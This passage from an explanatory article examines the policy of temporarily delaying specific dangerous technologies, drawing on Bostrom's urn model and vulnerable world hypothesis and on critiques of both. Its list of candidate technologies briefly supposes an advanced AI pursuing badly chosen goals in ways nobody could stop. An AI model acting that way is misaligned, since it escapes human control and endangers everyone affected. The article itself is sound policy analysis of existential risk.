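# Selective temporary restraint of dangerous technologies as a response to existential risk

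## What is selective temporary restraint?

Selective temporary restraint is the policy of delaying one category of technology for a limited time, on the grounds that it might destroy civilization, while other technologies go ahead. The category could be a type of virus experiment, a class of self-copying machine, or artificial intelligence above some level of ability. People who favor the policy usually expect the technology to arrive eventually, but want it delayed until someone has built a defense against it or learned how to make it safe.

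The policy is selective because it restrains one category of technology and leaves the rest of science and industry alone. People who agree about the danger have disagreed about how broad that category should be. The policy is temporary because it ends on a set date, such as two years from now, or when a condition is met, such as the development of a working vaccine. The restraint can be a complete stop to a defined activity (a moratorium, or pause) or only a slowdown, and it can apply to research, development or deployment. For example, a government could let scientists study the genome of a virus but forbid them to assemble the virus, or let a company build a machine but forbid the company to sell it.

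Selective temporary restraint differs from relinquishment, which means giving up a line of technology with no plan to resume and, in its most general form, would cover modern technology as a whole. Permanent bans are narrower but also have no built-in end. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, contains no clause under which states may one day start making such weapons again. Ordinary safety regulation lets an activity continue under certain conditions. Aviation authorities, for example, let airlines fly, investigate crashes and tighten the rules in response. Restraint is for cases in which even the first accident would be too harmful to accept.

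Writers on the subject use different terms. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), reserves "restraint" for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely and treats "delay" as the milder option, so selective temporary restraint is closer to what Maas calls delay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), uses "capability restraint" for the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. One developer or many can exercise this restraint. A company ahead of its competitors can use its lead for safety work without anyone else's agreement, but it gains only as much time as its lead allows. Carlsmith also doubts that restraint is best understood as one big pause, and prefers a standing arrangement in which developers may begin each new stage only once they meet a safety standard.

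### The kinds of risk involved

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's future potential. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished such risks from disasters that humanity could recover from. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone is an existential risk, unlike a world war fought with conventional weapons or, in Bostrom's view, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan.

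He did count the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk. There was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the people deciding in 1945 had only their best estimate. Anyone deciding whether to hold back an untried technology is in much the same position.

Many of these technologies are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice instead produced a modified mousepox virus that killed 100 percent of unvaccinated mice and 50 percent of vaccinated ones. They soon published the work in the open literature. The virus does not affect people, but a similar change might make human smallpox deadlier. Choosing what to restrain can be hard in such cases, because a rule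 against this experiment would have had to prohibit a pest-control project.

State risk is danger that accumulates with each month or year spent in a situation. Asteroids are the usual example. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that, unless someone deflects it, a large asteroid is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it can happen. Step risk is danger that comes from advancing to a new level of technology, however long the advance takes. Any danger people saw in the first atomic test came from the single detonation, so preparing for twice as long would not have doubled it.

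Bostrom popularized these two terms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than any human. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first such system as a step risk. The total risk would jump, then probably stop rising, because either a catastrophe would already have happened or the system could prevent all later ones.

Delay automatically adds to a state risk, but it doesn't by itself change a step risk. A laboratory that sits idle for five years still faces the same step afterwards. Delay reduces overall risk only if somebody uses the time to make the step safer, and by more than the state risk that builds up meanwhile. Andy Fitch, interviewing the philosopher Toby Ord, summarized the usual advice as meeting state risks as fast as possible and managing transition risks (another name for step risks) as sustainably as possible.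 According to the EA Forum entry, which is more cautious about step risks, there is no general presumption for or against postponing a step.

### The usual candidates

Five technologies are most often proposed for restraint. An advanced AI much more capable than people might pursue badly chosen goals in ways that nobody could stop. Engineered pathogens could combine a high death rate with a long latent period, which would let them spread widely before anyone noticed. Mirror-image bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems, which recognize molecules by their shape, might fail to attack them. Molecular nanotechnology, or building things atom by atom, could produce bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves and consume the biosphere. Some climate engineering, above all spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, could let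 one country alter the climate of all the others. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return quickly.

Most of these technologies can make copies of themselves, which is why a small accident or a single malicious person could do so much harm. Climate engineering can't copy itself, but it is a candidate for restraint because its effects are planetary from the start.

### From relinquishment to timing

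The present debate goes back to "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," an essay Bill Joy published in *Wired* in the spring of 2000. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. The Register (2000) reported that his main worry was destructive self-replication arising from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought these fields more dangerous than 20th-century weapons of mass destruction. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and the resources of a large government, and Joy expected the new technologies to need neither.

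Joy did not believe that anyone could build adequate shields. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, in a passage Maas quotes in the Verfassungsblog essay. By relinquishment he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. The proposal was only partly selective, because the three fields that worried him covered a large share of modern science, and relinquishment does not imply that work will resume.

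Max More, a philosopher and advocate of using technology to enhance human beings, was among those who replied quickly. He argued in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, and could hardly expect to do better at controlling every company and hidden group on Earth. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought coercion would turn it into a dystopia.

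The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, was a more sympathetic critic. He accepted the danger and said he had helped bring it to Joy's attention. He disagreed over what he called the "granularity" of relinquishment, and described three levels of it. The broadest was renouncing technology altogether, as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted. Giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was less sweeping but, Kurzweil thought, still untenable, because a general trend toward smaller devices was leading to nanotechnology and many separate projects were pursuing it for different reasons. Abandoning it would also drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He could support giving up particular designs. His example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, under which engineers would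 not develop physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. He also mentioned a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. Under that ban, a replicator would have to get the instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

Kurzweil proposed this as one safeguard among several. He wrote that professional ethics "should include such 'fine-grained' relinquishment," and he also wanted regulation, technical defenses and computer-assisted surveillance. He pointed to computer viruses as an encouraging precedent. By his estimate, defenses had kept the damage from viruses below a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks. The comparison is weaker than he supposed, because programmers built those defenses by trial and error after attacks, and an existential catastrophe leaves no chance to try again. Kurzweil answered that people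 would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. They might, but they would still have to do so before the first disaster.

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrived and perhaps in what order. He gave the name "differential technological development" to the strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first.

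Bostrom also worked through a hypothetical case that closely fits selective temporary restraint. In it, a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision. Other laboratories are close behind, and dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a defense against them. Bostrom thought regulation need not ban assemblers, but it would have to limit their uses "temporarily but effectively," with thorough monitoring, until reliable countermeasures were in place. As a last resort, he was prepared to consider force against states that refused to join.

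The order in which technologies arrive can also be a reason to develop one sooner. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could shorten the dangerous gap between the first nanoreplicators and the defenses against them, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. By 2014 he gave more weight to the reasons for waiting. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book, he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable, in large part because he judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. He returned to the timing question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering it from the standpoint of people already alive.

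### The argument in five premises

The case for holding back a given technology rests on five claims.

1. The technology may cause an existential catastrophe.
2. People can identify it, or the dangerous part of it, in time to hold it back.
3. Delay lets protection or knowledge grow, so that the technology is less dangerous when it does arrive.
4. The delay costs less than the risk it removes.
5. Enough of those able to develop the technology will comply.

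If all five claims are true, society should restrain the technology for as long as they remain true. Advocates have to make the argument separately for each technology, and the conclusions can differ. Someone might accept all five claims for mirror-image bacteria, from which few people expect great benefits, but reject the fourth for AI, from which many people do.

The first claim is that a technology might pose an existential risk. Bostrom later compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Supporting the claim requires showing that a particular technology has a large enough chance of being a black ball to matter, not that it is certain to be one.

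Whether anyone can spot the danger in time is more contentious. Kurzweil and Michael Dertouzos, of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, debated this in *Technology Review* (*Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*). Dertouzos held that people had proved incapable of judging where technologies were headed, so they should not give one up based on reasoning alone. Kurzweil replied that we can see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make a self-replicating pathogen without foreseeing every use of biotechnology. That seems right, but Kurzweil also reported a consensus among nanotechnologists that self-replication would be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner. More than half the decade has passed, and the free-living replicators that Joy feared are still hypothetical. Recognizing a type of danger is evidently easier than predicting when it will arrive, and a temporary policy needs at least a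 rough date.

A permanent ban does not need the third claim, because it works, if it works, by keeping the technology away. Temporary restraint eventually lets the technology arrive, so the delay has to achieve something in the meantime. Carlsmith gives the hopeful version for AI, "Safety progress takes time," and infers that developers who move too fast for safety progress to keep up will fail. Time alone is not enough, because somebody has to do the research and the restraint has to allow it.

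The drawbacks of restraint are delayed benefits and whatever state risk builds up during the wait. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were canceled because someone might misuse the technology. His question is a much stronger objection to giving up biotechnology as a whole than to a two-year halt to one kind of virus experiment. This difference is a large part of the appeal of selective, temporary restraint.

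The level of compliance needed depends on the technology. Bostrom observed that imperfectly enforced rules may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since minor cheating does little damage. But for machines that replicate in the wild, he wrote, "even a single breach could be terminal."

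## What do the urn and the vulnerable world hypothesis say?

The comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Each ball stands for a possible idea, discovery or invention. Besides the black balls, the urn holds white ones, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which are moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad.

So far people have drawn many white balls, some gray ones and no black one. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball to luck, since nobody has been especially careful. European ocean travel and weapons were arguably a black ball for many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia, but those societies had not invented them. Nobody can put a black ball back in the urn. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," Bostrom writes, so any precaution that depends on keeping the ball in the urn has to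 come before the draw.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine." Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. Atomic bombs turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had instead discovered a bomb that anyone could make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

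Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If he and Albert Einstein had convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered what the danger was, and some of them would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. The government could then have tried to confiscate the ingredients, but no civilization can do without metal, and pieces of glass would have remained in the landscape for a long time.

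In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, nihilists, extortionists and curious people blow up many cities, and the survivors live under constant surveillance without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic scenario, society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

In reality only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one, mostly because fissile material is hard to make. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that energy is not the obstacle. At five cents per kilowatt hour, the electricity equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion costs around $50,000, and he estimates that the American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton. In 1933 nobody knew whether a bomb would be hard to build.

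### The hypothesis itself

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely," unless they have moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He means the present state of the world, which has three relevant features:

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 percent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
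- Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion people, and as a share of humanity it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

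Humanity could recover from an event that only just met this definition, so the threshold is well below existential catastrophe. Bostrom set it there because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in government, and he thought people would accept such changes to avoid something much less bad than extinction. He also mentions a stricter version that covers only existential catastrophes. Anyone who defends restraint on grounds of existential risk needs this stricter version. Good evidence that a small group will one day be able to kill two billion people would support the main hypothesis but would not settle the stricter one.

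Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. A vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy means of destruction, and it closes when a defense becomes reasonably affordable. If no defense is possible, it stays open unless people lose the ability to make the weapon.

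### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types according to who causes the destruction and why. The usefulness of delay differs a good deal among them.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilization with it. The example is easy nukes, which Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use whatever the punishment. That is more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. A weapon that is harder to make can still create a Type-1 vulnerability if each use does more damage. Most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If they could make a pathogen that kills billions in the same time, civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

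Delay would help against the pathogen if researchers used the time to develop a vaccine or some other defense. It would help much less against the glass-and-battery bomb, because there may be no defense to develop. Everyone capable of making the discovery would also have to hold back, since one cautious laboratory makes almost no difference when others continue the work.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike." By the mid-1960s, both the United States and the Soviet Union could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because their missile submarines were hard to find, and this made striking first unattractive. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each country would have had reason to attack in a crisis, out of fear that the other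 was about to.

If both superpowers had agreed to delay submarine-tracking technology, they could have used the time to protect their weapons in other ways or to negotiate. A delay by only one superpower would have achieved little. The delay might have to be long, because holdouts and domestic opposition can stall international agreements for decades.

Type 2b covers damage that a great many people cause together, each contributing a little for ordinary reasons. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming," in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of 3. He guesses that half the world's population might take part in a harmful practice that saved each of them less than 1 percent of their annual income. Delay is worthwhile here if a harmless substitute, such as cheap clean energy, is on the way, and if the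 delay begins before people depend on the harmful technology and covers most of the world.

In a Type 0 vulnerability, a technology with a hidden risk causes a catastrophe by accident. People use it because they believe the benefits outweigh the harms. They would do so even if they were perfectly coordinated. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example, a particle physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible. Bostrom thinks that if it did happen, a mistake in the calculations would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

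This type gives the clearest case for delay, because scientists can use the time to check their work. But competition can still prevent them from waiting. Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. They would presumably have wanted all of humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might not, so they might well have tested the bomb anyway. If the atmosphere had then caught fire, rivalry would have helped cause the accident, so Bostrom says the case fits Type 2a.

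### The arithmetic of the urn

Suppose that one ball in 1,000 is black, that the urn is so large that this share never noticeably changes, and that the draws are independent. The chance of surviving one draw is 0.999, so the chance of surviving *n* draws is 0.999^*n*. That is about 37 percent for 1,000 draws and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 draws. A civilization that keeps drawing at random will eventually draw a black ball, however small the share of black balls is.

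Drawing more slowly does not change these figures. A civilization that makes ten draws a year takes a century to make 1,000, and one that makes five a year takes two centuries, but each has a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. After the first hundred years, the slower civilization has a 61 percent chance of being alive, compared with 37 percent for the faster one, because it has made only 500 draws and has half as many inventions. Its next 500 draws will be just as dangerous as they were for the faster civilization.

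Slowing down does postpone the loss. On average, the black ball turns up on the 1,000th draw, which comes after 100 years at the faster pace and 200 at the slower. Many people would value the extra century, and Bostrom remarks that many would prefer a disaster to come after they and their loved ones have died. But this is a reason to slow all invention, not to hold back one technology while the others go ahead.

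Survival over 1,000 draws improves only if the share of black balls among those drawn goes down. Suppose people could recognize some of the black balls by touch and leave them in the urn:

| Policy | Chance that a draw is black | Chance of surviving 1,000 draws | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw at random, ten a year | 1 in 1,000 | 37 percent | 100 years |
| Draw at random, five a year | 1 in 1,000 | 37 percent | 200 years |
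| Recognize and leave half the black balls | about 1 in 2,000 | 61 percent | 100 years |
| Recognize and leave nine in ten | about 1 in 10,000 | 90 percent | 100 years |

Halving the speed achieves nothing by this measure, while recognizing half of the black balls raises the chance of survival from 37 to 61 percent. In the original urn, however, nobody can tell a ball's color before it is drawn. Bostrom admits that slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones "doesn't really make sense" in that model.

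### Textures, strings and a tubular urn

Bostrom therefore modifies the urn. The balls now have textures that correlate with their colors, so feeling a ball gives some clue to its color before anyone pulls it out. Strings or elastic bands connect some of the balls, so pulling one out drags others along. The urn is also long and narrow, so people can't reach some balls until they have removed others. For example, a society with jet planes is unlikely to be using flint axes. Finally, many people reach into the urn at once, hoping for wealth, fame and citations.

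Selective temporary restraint makes sense only in this modified urn. People can use texture to decide which balls to leave alone for now. The order of the draws also matters in this urn, because one ball can make another safe. Suppose that an engineered virus would be a black ball unless a certain vaccine is drawn first. If the two arrive in random order, the vaccine comes first half the time. If people hold back the virus until they have the vaccine, the vaccine always comes first, and they can lift the restraint as soon as it arrives.

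The strings make restraint more difficult. Holding back one dangerous ball may also hold back useful ones tied to it, and pulling out a useful one may bring the dangerous one along. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the parts of technology and the sciences beneath them are "so intertwined" that, in the long run, holding back one dangerous kind would mean eliminating all technological progress. His evidence was the effort to keep secret military science separate from open science, which in his view succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time. His argument is a strong objection to giving up a technology forever but a weaker one to temporary restraint, since five years could be long enough to finish a vaccine.

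### What Bostrom would and would not hold back

Bostrom calls technological relinquishment in its general form "exceedingly unpromising." He counts scientific ideas, ways of organizing people and even ideologies as technology, so stopping technological development would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity worldwide, which he considers unrealistic. If it did succeed, he adds, it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently.

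Bostrom does support limited curtailment. His main example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. It could let a country make bomb-grade material with less energy and a smaller plant, which would remove some of the obstacles that have kept nuclear weapons rare. The benefit might be slightly cheaper nuclear power. Bostrom thinks that isn't worth the risk and would discourage the research. He also thinks people should avoid work on biological weapons and on any climate engineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate by themselves. For DNA synthesis machines, which have many good uses, he advises only thinking twice before speeding up their development.

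Bostrom rejects the defense that someone else will make the discovery anyway, arguing that a scientist whose work doesn't affect when a discovery arrives is wasting time and money and should stop for that reason. If the work does affect the timing, even a month can matter. Suppose a new technology carries a 1 percent risk of disaster every month until a defense is ready. Delaying the technology by a month, while work on the defense continues, removes about one percentage point of risk.

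This reasoning depends on a defense arriving. Some vulnerabilities may last for a very long time, either because the defense is much harder to develop than the weapon or because attackers would have the advantage even at technological maturity, when people have nearly as much control over nature as they could ever achieve. Without a defense, delaying easy nukes by ten years would only postpone the danger, though the delay would be worth more if countries used it to build institutions that could cope with such weapons. Bostrom suggests that civilization may be getting better at handling such dangers, but he concludes that buying time cannot solve lasting vulnerabilities on its own. For a general solution, he turns to much stronger global governance and preventive policing, including mass surveillance.

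### Is destruction getting easier?

In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), about a draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable. Many people in the technology industry were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes and computer hacking, but Hanson had yet to see anyone produce "a data series displaying such a trend" for any of these harms.

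He later added two remarks in support. The writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, who had commented on drafts of Bostrom's paper, had looked at an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were only about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

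The request is fair, and people who say the danger is already rising ought to be able to meet it. But the hypothesis does not require a trend. In the easy-nukes story, the danger arrives during a single walk, and a graph drawn the day before would have given no warning. A flat trend for small groups also has little bearing on wars between states. The steep climb to the hydrogen bomb in Sandberg's data is more relevant there. The remarks also date from 2012 and 2018, so they do not cover later developments in biology or computing.

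Hanson's broader worry was that, as lawyers say, "bad cases make bad law." Policies designed around extreme and unlikely scenarios may go wrong, and for every such scenario that calls for more government there may be another that calls for less. This is a strong objection to permanent new surveillance powers, but a weaker one to a two-year halt to one kind of experiment, because a government can lift the halt if the fear behind it turns out to be mistaken.

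### White balls that add up to collapse

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that the urn leaves out an important danger. He replaces it with a robot exploring an unfamiliar landscape in search of rewards. The robot might fall into a trap, which corresponds to drawing a black ball. It might also dig so much that the ground caves in, which corresponds to civilization collapsing under an accumulation of white and gray balls, none of them dangerous by itself.

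The mechanism is dependence on many parts. If a system needs every one of its parts to work, and part *i* fails with probability *F_i*, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F_1*)(1 − *F_2*)…(1 − *F_N*). A system with 100 parts, each with a 1 percent chance of failing, has a 63 percent chance of failing. In Manheim's example, a family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow what it lacked from the neighbors. A modern farm may need satellite navigation, specialized computer chips and remote servers that thousands of other farms also use. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint had been buying pigment from the same factory, which the disaster had shut down.

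Manheim lists assumptions that his hypothesis depends on. New technology must keep favoring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications. Economic growth must not produce so much surplus that backups become easy to afford. Weaknesses must also remain hard to spot. He concedes that computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults. His examples, which include a shortage of car paint, show that hidden dependence is common, but such disruptions are far less severe than the end of civilization. He thinks the risk in farming is probably not yet critical.

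The two hypotheses are compatible, as Manheim says. Bostrom's formal statement refers to a set of capabilities and does not require a single fatal invention. But their practical consequences differ. Selective restraint does little against fragility, because there is no dangerous category of technology to hold back. Manheim recommends investing in technologies that make critical systems more resilient, which is worth doing whether or not the urn contains a black ball.

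### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

Nielsen proposes a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He thinks most people in science and technology assume something like this, usually without arguing for it. He assumed it himself for most of his life, but now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously. In his view, the two sides disagree about whether cheap and simple "recipes for ruin" are possible.

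To show how such a recipe might stay hidden, Nielsen describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then someone learns enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium catches fire, takes more oxygen from the surrounding carbon dioxide, and burns across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example still shows how a danger can seem absurd until shortly before someone can cause it.

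Some people argue that if a simple recipe for ruin existed, it would already have arisen by chance. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, whereas a person who understands the physics can go straight to the promising ones.

He also criticizes Bostrom's framework on two grounds. The first is that a ball's color is not fixed. Whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity to it, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. This strengthens the case for temporary restraint, because a technology can become safer while people wait for it. The second is that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual sense, because it concerns every technology that anyone might ever invent, and even a disaster would not prove that disaster had been nearly inevitable.

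That is a good reason not to base policy on the hypothesis alone, but the case for restraint doesn't depend on it. A government deciding whether to allow a particular virus experiment has to estimate how dangerous that experiment is, and it can gather evidence about this without knowing what else is in the urn.

### Would it be safer to draw faster?

Maxwell Tabarrok reaches the opposite conclusion from the urn in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022). He argues that if some balls can neutralize others, drawing more of them at once can reduce the risk. If an urn holds one black ball and one white ball that neutralizes it, someone who draws one at a time has a 50 percent chance of getting the black ball first, but would be safe drawing both together.

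Faster research can also reduce the danger. If a weapon is due in 10 years and its antidote in 20, there is a dangerous gap of 10 years. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in 5 and 10 years, and the gap would be only 5. Tabarrok adds that clumsy restraint can backfire by delaying antidotes along with weapons. A ban on laser enrichment of uranium would probably stop companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want it for nuclear power, but have much less effect on North Korea.

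This is the strongest reply to people who want to slow down technology in general. But it assumes that every black ball has an antidote, and Bostrom thinks some may not. A shorter gap between weapon and antidote also doesn't help if the weapon does its damage in the first month. In Tabarrok's own examples, selective restraint would do better than speed, provided that people can tell the weapon from the antidote, because delaying only the weapon by ten years would close the gap entirely. Tabarrok accepts that the best reason to slow down would be that it made people better at choosing which ball to draw next, but he doubts that governments can choose accurately enough. The disagreement is therefore about how much people can tell about a ball before they draw it.

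### Replies from philosophy and security studies

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object that the hypothesis turns risks into threats. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk is a condition that might someday lead to harm, and there is no end to such conditions. If governments may take emergency measures against the mere possibility of a threat, they can take them at any time. Hobson and Corry also ask who would get to speak for humanity, and suspect a global security elite would do so in pursuit of its own interests.

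Bostrom treats the hypothesis as one reason in favor of surveillance and world government, to be weighed against others, and gives no overall verdict on either. The objection applies fully to restraint that lasts until the danger has passed, if the people in charge also decide whether it has, but it has less force against restraint that covers one activity and ends on a known date.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković wants more restraint at the source and less policing afterwards. He argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024) that random draws from an urn are too crude a picture of technology, because every technology develops out of neighboring ones through steps that engineers can describe. He proposes mapping the whole "tech tree," a term from strategy games for a chart of which inventions lead to which, so that researchers could locate the black balls in advance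 and leave them in the urn. He compares Bostrom's despair about relinquishment to that of a driver who gives up on a broken-down car after seeing thousands of unfamiliar parts, when a good mechanic would know where to look.

A mechanic has seen many broken cars of the same kind, but nobody has ever seen a black ball. Ćirković's answer to those who think the map would be too complex is that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before someone did them. He concedes that this does not show the problem is solvable, though he thinks the burden of proof lies with the skeptics. Even a partial map would give people more clues to go by. But anyone who got hold of it would also learn where the black balls are, and the mapmakers would have the same problem as Szilard, who could not explain the danger to his colleagues without spreading it.

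## Can dangerous technologies be singled out in time?

Singling out a dangerous technology in time means judging it before anyone has used it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people so often fail at this. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Policy writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

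One of Collingridge's examples is the car. In the early 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. At that time, Britain could still have controlled how the whole industry developed, but nobody foresaw the smog or the traffic deaths.

Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct, so that people could notice and undo their mistakes, rather than relying on better forecasts to solve the problem. That advice suits leaded gasoline, which did decades of harm before refiners stopped making it, but not a technology whose first serious accident could be an existential catastrophe. Restraint against existential risk has to begin in the early phase, so it only works where people already know something about the danger.

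People can sometimes identify a dangerous technology before anyone builds it. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated on paper how destructive a uranium bomb would be, five years before anyone exploded one. They could do so because the harm followed from physics. To foresee the harm from cars, the commission on motor cars would have had to predict how millions of people would live once they owned one, which is much harder.

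### Ranking technologies instead of forecasting them

Differential technological development, a strategy Bostrom proposed in 2002, aims to have protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. It requires less foresight than a full forecast because people applying it only have to judge which of two technologies should come first. In biology, Bostrom wanted governments to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Governments can see that sensors should arrive before a future weapon without knowing the weapon in detail.

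Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors refined the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They separated technologies that increase risk from those that reduce it, and pointed out that the second group works in several ways. Some make a risky technology safer, as a built-in weakness might do for an engineered microbe. Others, such as vaccines, protect people without changing the risky technology. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as low-emission power does when it replaces coal. A good substitute makes restraint far easier, because it satisfies most of the people who would otherwise want the dangerous version.

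Governments can still misjudge which technologies are dangerous. Research on how viruses escape the immune system helps people design vaccines, but it would also help someone design a virus that evades those vaccines. Software that finds security flaws protects a company if the company runs it before attackers do. Whether such technologies are dangerous depends on who has the knowledge and when, so a government can't classify them permanently.

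Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers to concentrate on speeding up protective technologies rather than restraining dangerous ones. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc," or defensive acceleration, which favors technologies that make defense easier than attack, preferably without putting a central authority in charge. His examples include better indoor air, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to identify the dangerous technology in advance. Clean air, for example, helps against any airborne pathogen, including those that no one has thought of yet.

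Acceleration alone works only if the defenses are ready in time, and Buterin did not rely on that entirely. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, he was willing to consider a worldwide "soft pause" on AI if milder measures such as liability rules were not enough. The pause would cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

### Uranium lasers and DNA machines

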